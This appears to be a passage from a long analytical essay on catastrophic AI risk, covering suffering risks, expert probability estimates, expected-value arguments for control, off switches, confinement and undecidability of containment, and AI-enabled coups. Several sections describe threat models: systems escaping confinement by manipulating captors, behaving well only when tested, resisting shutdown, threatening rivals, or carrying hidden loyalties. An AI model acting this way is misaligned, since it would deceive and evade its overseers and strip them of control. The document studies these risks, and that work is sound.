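A second route is conflict. If one powerful system cares about the welfare of minds and a rival doesn't, the rival could threaten to create a great many suffering minds unless the first gave up some of its resources. If the first refused, the rival might carry out the threat so that others would believe its next one. Kidnappers use the same logic, and it would work best against the systems that cared most. Both sides would usually do better to strike a deal, but negotiations could fail for the reasons Goldstein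 gives about war.

The last route is deliberate cruelty, as in Ellison's story about AM. An AI system would be unlikely to become sadistic by accident, but some people already are. Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that sadistic or psychopathic leaders are a long-term danger because new technology could greatly increase and prolong their power. A cruel ruler today can harm only the people he can reach, and only until he dies. Lock-in would remove the time limit, and digital minds could put far more victims within his reach.

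Some people rank these outcomes as worse than extinction because extinction ends all human suffering, while a suffering catastrophe creates more of it than history has contained. People can agree with this ranking without thinking that only suffering matters. Most people would prefer a painless death to decades of torture, and many would say the same about humanity.

Judging one outcome to be worse than another doesn't settle how much effort should go into preventing it. Suppose a good future has a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0, and a project could lower either the chance of extinction by one percentage point or the chance of a suffering catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. In both cases, a good future would take the place of the outcome prevented. The second choice is better only if the suffering catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as the good future is good. People who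 weigh suffering very heavily will accept that ratio and others will reject it, and better forecasts would not resolve the disagreement because it is about values.

Critics doubt that these ideas can guide decisions. Nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer, and nobody has observed AI systems making threats of this kind. The predicted outcomes also depend on long chains of assumptions about space travel, digital minds and how superintelligences would behave. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can seem to outweigh every ordinary concern, and this reasoning can justify almost anything. It is also hard to tell which actions would help. For example, teaching an AI system a lot about human feelings might make it kinder, but it could also help a hostile system make more effective threats.

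These criticisms are strong reasons not to make large sacrifices for the sake of s-risks alone. They are weaker objections to precautions that require little sacrifice, such as studying how threats between AI systems escalate, or refusing to build systems that reward cruelty. The by-product route also has a precedent in farming, which shows that an intelligent species can cause suffering on a huge scale without meaning to. The other two routes depend more on speculation about who will hold power and what they will want.

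### Would containing one machine prevent these outcomes?

Suppose engineers fully contained the world's most capable AI system, so that it could affect things outside its computers only through answers its operators had checked.

| Outcome | Would this containment prevent it? |
|---|---|
| That system seizes power and dominates people | Yes, for as long as the containment held |
| Machines gradually replace people in the economy, culture and the state | No, because many less capable systems could do this while obeying their owners |
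| People's skills fade until they can't take work back | No, because people can come to depend on checked answers too |
| A ruler makes his power permanent | No, because a contained and obedient system might suit him very well |
| Suffering as a by-product | Only partly, because simulated minds could suffer inside the container |
| Suffering through threats | Partly, if the system couldn't send threats or carry them out |

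The fifth row is odd because even a perfectly contained system could create suffering on a large scale if computer programs can suffer. Engineers design containment to protect the world from the system, so they may pay little attention to what happens inside it. To detect such suffering, operators would need to inspect what the system was computing as well as what it could access.

The problems in the second and third rows are harder to fix with better engineering. Chin distinguishes harm caused by one agent from harm that arises when many agents interact and can't be traced to any one of them. Gradual disempowerment is largely of the second kind. Stronger containment of every system would slow it down by making machines less useful as replacements for people, but this would give firms and governments a reason to loosen the containment. They would do so openly and often with their customers'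 approval.

Containing the most capable system would still be very valuable. If such a system seized power, it could quickly bring about any of the other outcomes, and voters, courts and owners would lose the chance to prevent those that would otherwise develop slowly.

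## How likely the worst cases are, and what follows from the odds

How much people should give up to keep advanced AI under control depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is without that control. There are no past cases to calculate this from, so researchers have estimated how likely each step leading to a catastrophe is, or asked experts for their best guesses.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

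In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of his six premises would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. The third column of the table shows the probability that a premise and all those before it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance so far | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
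| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Groups of specialised programs might do the same work |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look worth using | 40% | 20.8% | Tests should expose many faults, and training against power-seeking may work well |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller failures would come first and give people time to respond |
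| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost its power for good | 40% | 5.4% | Even $1 trillion of damage is very far from total disempowerment |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems in charge might create a good future |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity. He left out other dangers, such as people misusing obedient systems. In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

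The result changes a great deal with small changes of opinion. Carlsmith gave 40 per cent both to the claim that alignment is so much harder and to the claim that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered everyone. Raising both figures to 80 per cent would give a result of about 21 per cent, and lowering both to 20 per cent would give 1.3 per cent. Neither pair of figures would be eccentric, but the first result is 16 times the second. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures for the premises, his results ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

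Someone who was now certain that people could build such systems and would have strong incentives to do so, but who kept the other four numbers the same, would get an estimate of 9.9 per cent. That is close to Carlsmith's revised figure, though he may have reached his differently.

### How multiplying can mislead

A long chain of premises can make the estimated probability too low, because people are reluctant to call anything 99 per cent likely. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent for any step will give the conclusion of a six-step argument at most a 53 per cent chance, and at most 28 per cent if somebody splits the same argument into twelve steps.

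People also forget to assume the earlier steps when they judge the later ones. Suppose two claims each look 40 per cent likely alone, but either would be 80 per cent likely if the other were true. The chance that both are true is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, but someone who multiplied 0.4 by 0.4 would get 16 per cent. Yudkowsky calls errors of this kind the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith treats an estimate built on the premises as a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of them were false.

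A short argument can lead to the opposite error. "A superintelligence would want power and would take it" sounds like one claim but contains most of Carlsmith's steps, and a listener who finds it plausible may not notice how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also worried about his own figure because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. And most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it, which he expects has biased his judgement in ways he can't easily correct.

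As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, and then estimated how likely things were to go well. Every version gave a risk of about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak support, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks many people the question that Carlsmith asked himself. Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey, which drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences.

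*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 researchers' answers to a question about how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median (the middle answer) was 5 per cent. The mean was much higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction or lasting disempowerment gave a median probability of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They answered well before the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026.

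A quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes from these figures in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything". The researchers do disagree hugely, but three-quarters of those who answered gave at least 1 per cent, which is a remarkable thing for specialists to believe about their own subject.

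The wording doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment, so a researcher who answers 10 per cent might mean 9 per cent for extinction and 1 for disempowerment, or the reverse. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object to framing the question around extinction. But a different wording doesn't seem to have changed the answers much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a 2023 mean of 14.4 per cent for the risk within 100 years, not far below the 16.2 per cent researchers gave with no time limit.

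A more serious problem is that only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey replied. If those who didn't reply would have given an average of 5 per cent, the average for everyone would have been 6.3 per cent, about a third of the published figure. Grace and her co-authors took steps in 2023 to reduce and measure this kind of bias, partly by comparing how different groups responded. Such checks can show whether, say, younger researchers were more likely to take part, but not directly whether researchers worried about AI were.

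Estimates can vary widely depending on who answers. Before an event at Harvard University, the organisers put an adapted version of the 2023 question to their audience, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come. The two questions also differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

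### Forecasters and other experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, ran a forecasting tournament that included AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but few people changed their minds.

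In late spring 2026 the institute asked experts and forecasters about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report calls these polls the best attempt it has found at estimating such risks, because the institute later checks how accurate people's forecasts were. The report's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "probably not", though it describes the odds as still worryingly high. Checking accuracy works well for forecasts about the next year or two, but it helps less with extinction, because someone can be very good at predicting next year's AI systems and still have no particular insight into whether they will end the world.

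Surveys about "catastrophe" often cover outcomes much less severe than the worst cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks over the following five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. Five risks were still above that level with practical precautions.

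But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, even if nobody died, so Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, would qualify. The figures are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent. Some experts may believe that, but many of the risks overlap, so the experts may have counted the same disaster under several risks.

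The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the risk of human extinction before 2050, or of a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some declined to give a number because they thought nobody knew enough.

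Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers to estimate the existential risk from AI. Kauk warns that the answers aren't independent judgements, since the models have probably absorbed published polls in training. Polls of people can have the same problem, because an engineer who has read that most researchers say 10 per cent may repeat that figure, and the next pollster will count it as another expert opinion.

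### Individual estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, supported him in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026): "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

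Others gave their own views in the following weeks. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Paul Christiano's views, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quoted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's comments to the BBC. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* cited a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei. A note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several of the figures together and points out that they rest on different assumptions.

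| Person | Event | Period | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills everyone | Possibly ten years | 10% "doesn't seem unreasonable" | NDTV |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% | SMARTmania |
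| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | The Straits Times |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk", no number | Chivers |

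Averaging these estimates would be a mistake. Christiano is worried about a loss of control that might leave everyone alive, and Amodei's phrase could cover anything from a ruined economy to extinction. Williams is describing a world that takes no precautions, so he could give a far lower figure for the world he expects without contradicting himself.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event it describes. A 10 per cent chance within ten years is about 1 per cent a year, if the danger is the same every year. Spread over the 48 years between Carlsmith's revision and 2070, a 10 per cent chance is only about 0.2 per cent a year. Two people can therefore both say "10 per cent" when one of them thinks the yearly danger is about five times as high. On the same basis, Williams's figure is 33 per cent a year.

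These are also the opinions of people who chose to speak. Irving and Nanda gave theirs in filmed interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative, with an especially large number of safety researchers. Nanda called his own figure absurdly high. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

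### Whether the numbers mean anything

*The newsletter at a glance*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, lists a 2024 essay against such figures, subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They argue that a probability needs a basis, such as an insurer's count of past car accidents or an astronomer's calculation of an asteroid's path. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so in their view an expert's estimate is a personal hunch that a number makes look like a measurement. They also argue that knowing how to build AI systems doesn't give someone special knowledge of how civilisations end.

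The estimates themselves support much of this. Carlsmith's changed with his mood, and even the middle half of the researchers' estimates in the latest AI Impacts survey differed by a factor of at least 25.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove such claims right or wrong. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that will not prove Hubinger wrong, because he may have thought survival almost 90 per cent likely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of predictions of environmental disaster, recommends examining the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure.

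Carlsmith agrees that people should hold his numbers lightly. He gives them because one reader may take a phrase like "significant risk" to mean 1 per cent and another 30. Numbers also let a critic see which premise she disagrees with and by how much. He adds that people bet on the future through their actions, even if they make no forecast. A government that does nothing about AI because nobody knows the odds is acting as though the odds were low.

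*The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly argues that no objective probability is available but that subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities. Gizmodo reported that the AI Impacts researchers told readers to treat experts' predictions as one piece of evidence among others, not as "a reliable guide to objective truth".

A commenter on Hanania's article objected that some of the researchers who give low figures may be assuming that governments will regulate AI. Their optimism would then be no argument against regulation, since it depends on regulation happening.

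The critics are right that no decision should depend on whether the true figure is 5 or 10 per cent. But they haven't shown that the risk is small, and Narayanan doesn't claim to know that it is. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (Mounk, July 2026), he calls existential threats a valid worry. He expects many bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over decades, which would give people longer to notice what is going wrong. Uncertainty by itself justifies a wide range of estimates, including some alarming ones.

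### The argument from irreversible loss

People often take precautions without knowing the exact odds. A homeowner insures her house against fire although a fire in any given year is unlikely, because she could never afford to replace the house. The argument from irreversible loss applies this reasoning to AI. Control is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without control, *r* is the share of that risk that control would remove, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of control.

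Suppose control costs 5 per cent of a year's world income, and a catastrophe costs 1,000 per cent, or ten years' income. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent and control would halve it, the expected benefit of control is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 per cent of a year's income, twice its cost.

Control would break even in this example at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so people who put the risk at 10 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent can agree that it is worthwhile. But the quarter of AI researchers who answered 1 per cent or less would have no reason to support it, and neither would the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, for whom control would be worth only 1.9 units.

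Their answers would change if the loss were larger. The table keeps the cost at 5 and the share of risk removed at one half.

| Loss, in years of world income | Value of control if the risk is 2% | Risk at which control breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.001% |

Serious estimates of the risk range from about 0.4 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, a factor of about 250. The loss in the table varies by a factor of 10,000, and philosophers have defended larger differences. The conclusion therefore depends more on how bad a catastrophe would be than on how likely it is, and surveying computer scientists cannot settle how bad it would be.

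Much of the disagreement is about future generations. Someone who counts only people alive now will put the loss from extinction at about 8.3 billion lives. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 generations of that size, someone who counts them all equally will put the loss 10,000 times higher.

If the risk is a few per cent, proponents of control don't need to count future generations to make their case. Halving a 2 per cent risk of killing all 8.3 billion people alive today would save 83 million lives on average, about the population of Germany. Halving a one-in-a-billion risk would save about four. People who think the risk is that small but still want expensive precautions have to justify them by counting lives in the distant future.

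The share of risk that control would remove, *r*, gets much less attention than the other numbers, although halving it reduces the value of control just as much as halving the probability does. AI Impacts doesn't ask researchers about it, and few of the people in the table of estimates offered a figure. A country might control its own companies very well when most of the danger comes from abroad. If those companies accounted for a tenth of the risk and control removed half of their share, *r* would be 0.05. Control in the original example would then be worth 1 unit instead of 10, which is too little to outweigh its drawbacks.

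### Why it matters that the loss is permanent

People can relax their control of AI later if they find they don't need it, and their only losses will be those it caused in the meantime. But if they give up control and then find they needed it, they may never get it back. That is a reason to start with too much control rather than too little, as long as people expect to learn more about how much they need.

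Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system from its control. Releasing it would benefit the world by 10 units if the system is safe and harm it by 1,000 if it isn't, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it isn't. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10.2. The company could instead keep the system under control for a few years, find out whether it is safe, and release it only if it is. The delay would lose 5 units, so waiting has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 5, or 4.8.

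All of that gain comes from what the company learns. If it learns nothing, it has given up 5 units and still faces the same terrible risk if it releases the system. This argument is weakest for a system that behaves well only because it expects to be tested, since its owners may learn very little from years of good behaviour. Strict control then has to last much longer, or developers have to use the time to find better ways of telling what a system's goals are.

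The argument also assumes that people can relax control later. Officials and companies that gain power from controlling AI may be unwilling to give it up, and a ruler who used obedient AI to stay in power permanently would also cause an irreversible loss.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a probability by a loss can lead to absurd results when the loss is vast. The standard example is *Pascal's mugging*, a problem that Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom later turned into a story. In Bostrom's version, a mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal but has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet anyway, and promises to return the next day and use magic to give him an enormous number of extra days of happy life.

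Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in a quadrillion, so the mugger offers him ten quadrillion happy days. On average that comes to ten happy days, which are worth more than the wallet, and Pascal seems obliged to hand it over. If he becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise more.

The formula for control has the same weakness. If the loss is a quadrillion units, a one-in-a-billion risk makes control worth 500,000 units, against a cost of 5. Anyone who described a frightening enough disaster from any technology could then demand almost any sacrifice to prevent it. People would have to rank AI against particle accelerators and messages from space by the size of the disaster they could imagine from each.

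Philosophers have proposed several solutions, all with drawbacks. One is to put a ceiling on how bad a loss can be, but once a loss reaches the ceiling, doubling the number of deaths makes it no worse. Another is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in 50,000. But a thousand separate dangers with a chance of one in 100,000 each add up to a risk of about 1 per cent, and this rule would ignore all of them. A third is to believe people less the more they promise or threaten. That deals with muggers fairly well, but it might also lead people to dismiss a true warning because the danger it described was very large.

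Most proponents of strict control reply that they aren't in Pascal's position, because their probabilities aren't tiny. Carlsmith's low-end figure was about 1 per cent, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to worrying about AI at all, but a particular measure can do almost nothing about even a substantial risk. If the risk is 5 per cent and a new reporting rule would remove one ten-millionth of it, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 200 million. Someone who defends the rule by pointing to trillions of future people is arguing like Pascal's mugger, even though the danger is real. The rule needs a better defence, perhaps that it is cheap or that it would also catch ordinary accidents.

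### When control adds to the risk

The formula assumes that control can only reduce the chance of a catastrophe. If it also creates a new chance *a* of one, the condition becomes

(*p* × *r* − *a*) × *L* > *C*

In the original example, control lowers the risk by one percentage point. If it also added 0.6 points of risk, its benefit would fall to 4 units, less than its cost of 5. If it added 1.5 points, its benefit would be −5 units even before subtracting that cost.

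Strict control could make some of the worst outcomes more likely. If it gives a few people command of the most powerful systems, one of them could seize power more easily. Salib and Goldstein fear that systems under constant threat of shutdown would have more reason to resist. And if careful developers slow down, careless ones might overtake them.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general warning in *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can control without drastic measures, much as they have controlled earlier technologies. If they are right, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse, because the real problems would be familiar ones such as inequality. They haven't tried to assign probabilities to this view, and some of the doubts they raise about other people's predictions also apply to it.

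A larger loss *L* doesn't answer this objection, because it strengthens the case for control if control reduces risk overall, and strengthens the case against it just as much if control increases risk overall. Someone who believes that extinction would be infinitely bad still has to find out whether a particular measure makes it more or less likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into reducing uncertainty and into *resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover. Resilience measures such as food reserves are useful under most estimates of the risk, and they give nobody new power over AI systems. People who expect an AI system to take control will still want stricter measures as well.

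## The limits and costs of strict control

Strict control lowers the risk of catastrophe only while it works. The simplest reason to expect it to keep working is that people can switch off the computers AI systems run on.

### "Just switch it off"

Sienicki and Sienicki agree that in many settings an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard. But they point out that it works only if people notice the danger in time, if they can find and reach whatever needs stopping, and if stopping it does no more harm than letting it run.

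OpenAI says it can halt a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but in July it noticed the attack on Hugging Face six days too late to order a halt. An automatic switch could respond to warning signs before anyone understood the problem, but it would also respond to false alarms. If real emergencies came once in ten years and false alarms once a month, there would be about 120 needless shutdowns for every useful one, and staff would be tempted to make the switch less sensitive.

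A system may also run as many copies, in several countries and on several companies' machines, so stopping one leaves the rest running. Its output can stay in use even after all of them are stopped. If a system writes dosing guidelines for hospitals and gets one drug wrong, switching the system off prevents new mistakes, but doctors will go on using the faulty guideline until somebody finds every copy of it.

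The third condition is probably the hardest to meet, because people come to depend on systems that work well. If a bank would have to close without its loan software, its managers could switch the software off but would hesitate to do so on a mere suspicion. Sienicki and Sienicki propose keeping independent alternatives, trained people and a tested way of changing over.

A very capable system might also try to stop people from switching it off, unless it was as unsure of their values as the machine in the off-switch game. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that people watch closely, run in one place and can do without.

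### Vinge's prisoner

Confinement would make slow detection less dangerous, because a confined system could do little harm before anyone noticed. But the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" for a superhuman machine. He was answering Drexler, who thought rules or physical confinement would let people use such a machine's results safely.

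Vinge imagines a prisoner locked in a house with limited access to outside information, whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. An hour of the captors' time would give the prisoner about 114 years to think. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner could eventually offer some "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

More time to think would not by itself give a prisoner more information, though. If he knew almost nothing about his captors, he might spend a century on theories that one good look at them would disprove, and he could test those theories only at the captors' speed. Vinge himself doubts that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight. But today's language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they would start out knowing far more about their captors than Vinge's prisoner does.

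He argues separately that building in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines even if the rules worked perfectly. But competition doesn't always have this effect. Airliners take longer and cost more to develop because of safety rules, but cheaper, uncertified ones haven't replaced them, because governments don't let uncertified airliners carry passengers. For AI, enough governments would have to enforce similar rules and be able to tell which systems complied.

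### What no checker can decide

A more formal argument comes from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume the best case, in which engineers have written down exactly what counts as harm. They then ask whether one program could always determine correctly whether any other program would cause harm.

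Their proof relies on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that used it to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

Any program can be put inside a larger one that first runs it in isolation and then does something harmful. The larger program causes harm only if the original program finishes. A checker that could always determine whether a program causes harm would therefore also determine whether the original program finishes. Since the original could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

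Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The safe will stay shut forever only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran such a program past two million and the safe stayed shut, but that doesn't prove it always will.

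He also shows that people can confirm that a program breaks a prohibition by watching until it does, but that no set of rules whose verdicts a machine can check will clear every program that obeys the prohibition. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies a broader result, Rice's theorem, which covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over every possible input.

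The title *Superintelligence cannot be contained* overstates what the paper proves. Under the paper's definition, people can contain a machine only if they can block it whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A machine sealed in a vault and never consulted would not count as contained, because the vault would also block its harmless actions. The proof rules out a perfect filter, but not a container that errs on the side of blocking or an off switch that people use once they see something going wrong.

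The result also concerns the worst case. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will follow. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and watching each for 128 steps was enough to catch every one he could show was unsafe. But when he built programs to defeat particular checkers, all the checkers that took shortcuts failed every time. A misaligned system that wrote software or designed its own successor might produce programs more like those built to defeat checkers, so the reassuring result for random programs is weak evidence about the systems that worry people most.

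### Systems that people can verify

No method can verify every program, but some programs are easy to verify. A program that adds two numbers, prints the answer and stops will clearly never open a safe. Engineers can therefore limit themselves to designs they know how to check.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems from the start out of parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. They would also require every system to stop after a limited number of steps, because people can't judge the output of a system that never finishes. This method could produce an unlimited number of provably aligned systems, even though no test can determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned.

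Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the plan has large practical limits. A system that always stops can be checked in principle, but it may still be misaligned, and the check may take far too long. A 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 10⁹⁶ possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could test a system on all of them. Someone must also write a precise rule for what counts as an aligned answer, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty in practice.

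Restriction also blocks some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny abstract machines, a simple rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 72 to 47 per cent as the machines grew from three internal states to five.

Alfonseca and colleagues think that verifying restricted programs can't help with superintelligence. Engineers have done this for jobs such as scheduling trains, but people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, where its input is the state of the whole world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes a more hopeful case, describing systems that come with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the chance of breaking a safety rule. Such a guarantee needs a model of the system's surroundings, a precise statement of what is safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The model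 has to include only the parts of the world that matter to the safety rule.

A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Engineers might use a model of how the body absorbs insulin to prove that an insulin pump will never give a dangerous dose, and the pump could still harm a patient whose kidneys clear the drug unusually slowly. Doctors know most of what the pump's model should include, but nobody knows that much about what to include in a model for a system that advises a government on the economy. Verified systems could therefore do much useful work under strict control, but probably not everything people want a superintelligence to do.

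### How long control has to last

Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can have both control and safety, compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, he argues that keeping AI safe permanently would be like writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more. Nobody has done that with any complex software. He adds that AI systems will keep learning and changing, and that people would not get a second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

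Even a small yearly risk becomes large over time. If control had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent. These figures assume that the yearly risk never falls, although people might get better at control as they learned from small failures. They also count every failure equally, even though people recovered from all the failures of 2026.

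In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats containment as a supplement to alignment, useful mainly while people are still working out how to give a system good goals. Alfonseca and colleagues report his argument that even minimal communication with a confined superintelligence carries some risk, while complete isolation gives up the system's benefits. People would also have to contain every such system indefinitely, including those that other countries built. If containment failed, a system with good goals would be much less dangerous than one without them. This comparison is a much weaker argument against temporary control than against permanent control.

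Containment is still worth having, because developers may be wrong about a system's goals. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is misaligned, and a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned system would escape. Containment then cuts the chance of a misaligned system at large from 20 to 10 per cent. But escape is likely to get easier as systems become more capable, which would move the figure back towards 20 per cent.

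### Power for whoever holds the controls

Even if control works, the people who exercise it may be dangerous. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize a country. Plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and coups have failed because too many refused. Plotters would no longer need that cooperation if AI systems could do those jobs.

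Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company could replace people with AI systems loyal to one leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. Strict control makes the first and third easier if it gives a few people command of very obedient and capable systems.

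Proposed safeguards against AI-assisted coups include training AI systems to refuse to help, having independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most powerful capabilities. Such refusals conflict with the simplest kind of strict control, because the system has to judge which orders are illegal. A misaligned system might refuse a legitimate order to shut down on the grounds that the order is illegal.

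People can ease this conflict by making a system harder to direct than to stop. Suppose five officials oversee a system, and each has a one in ten chance of abusing the position. If the system acts on a major order only when all five agree, the chance that all five are corrupt is one in 100,000. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that at least one would do so for bad reasons is about 41 per cent. That is often a good trade, because people can usually restart a system they stopped by mistake but may not be able to reverse a coup. It is a worse trade if hospitals and banks depend on the system. The one in 100,000 figure is also far too low if all five officials owe their jobs to the same president.

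### Wrongs done to the system

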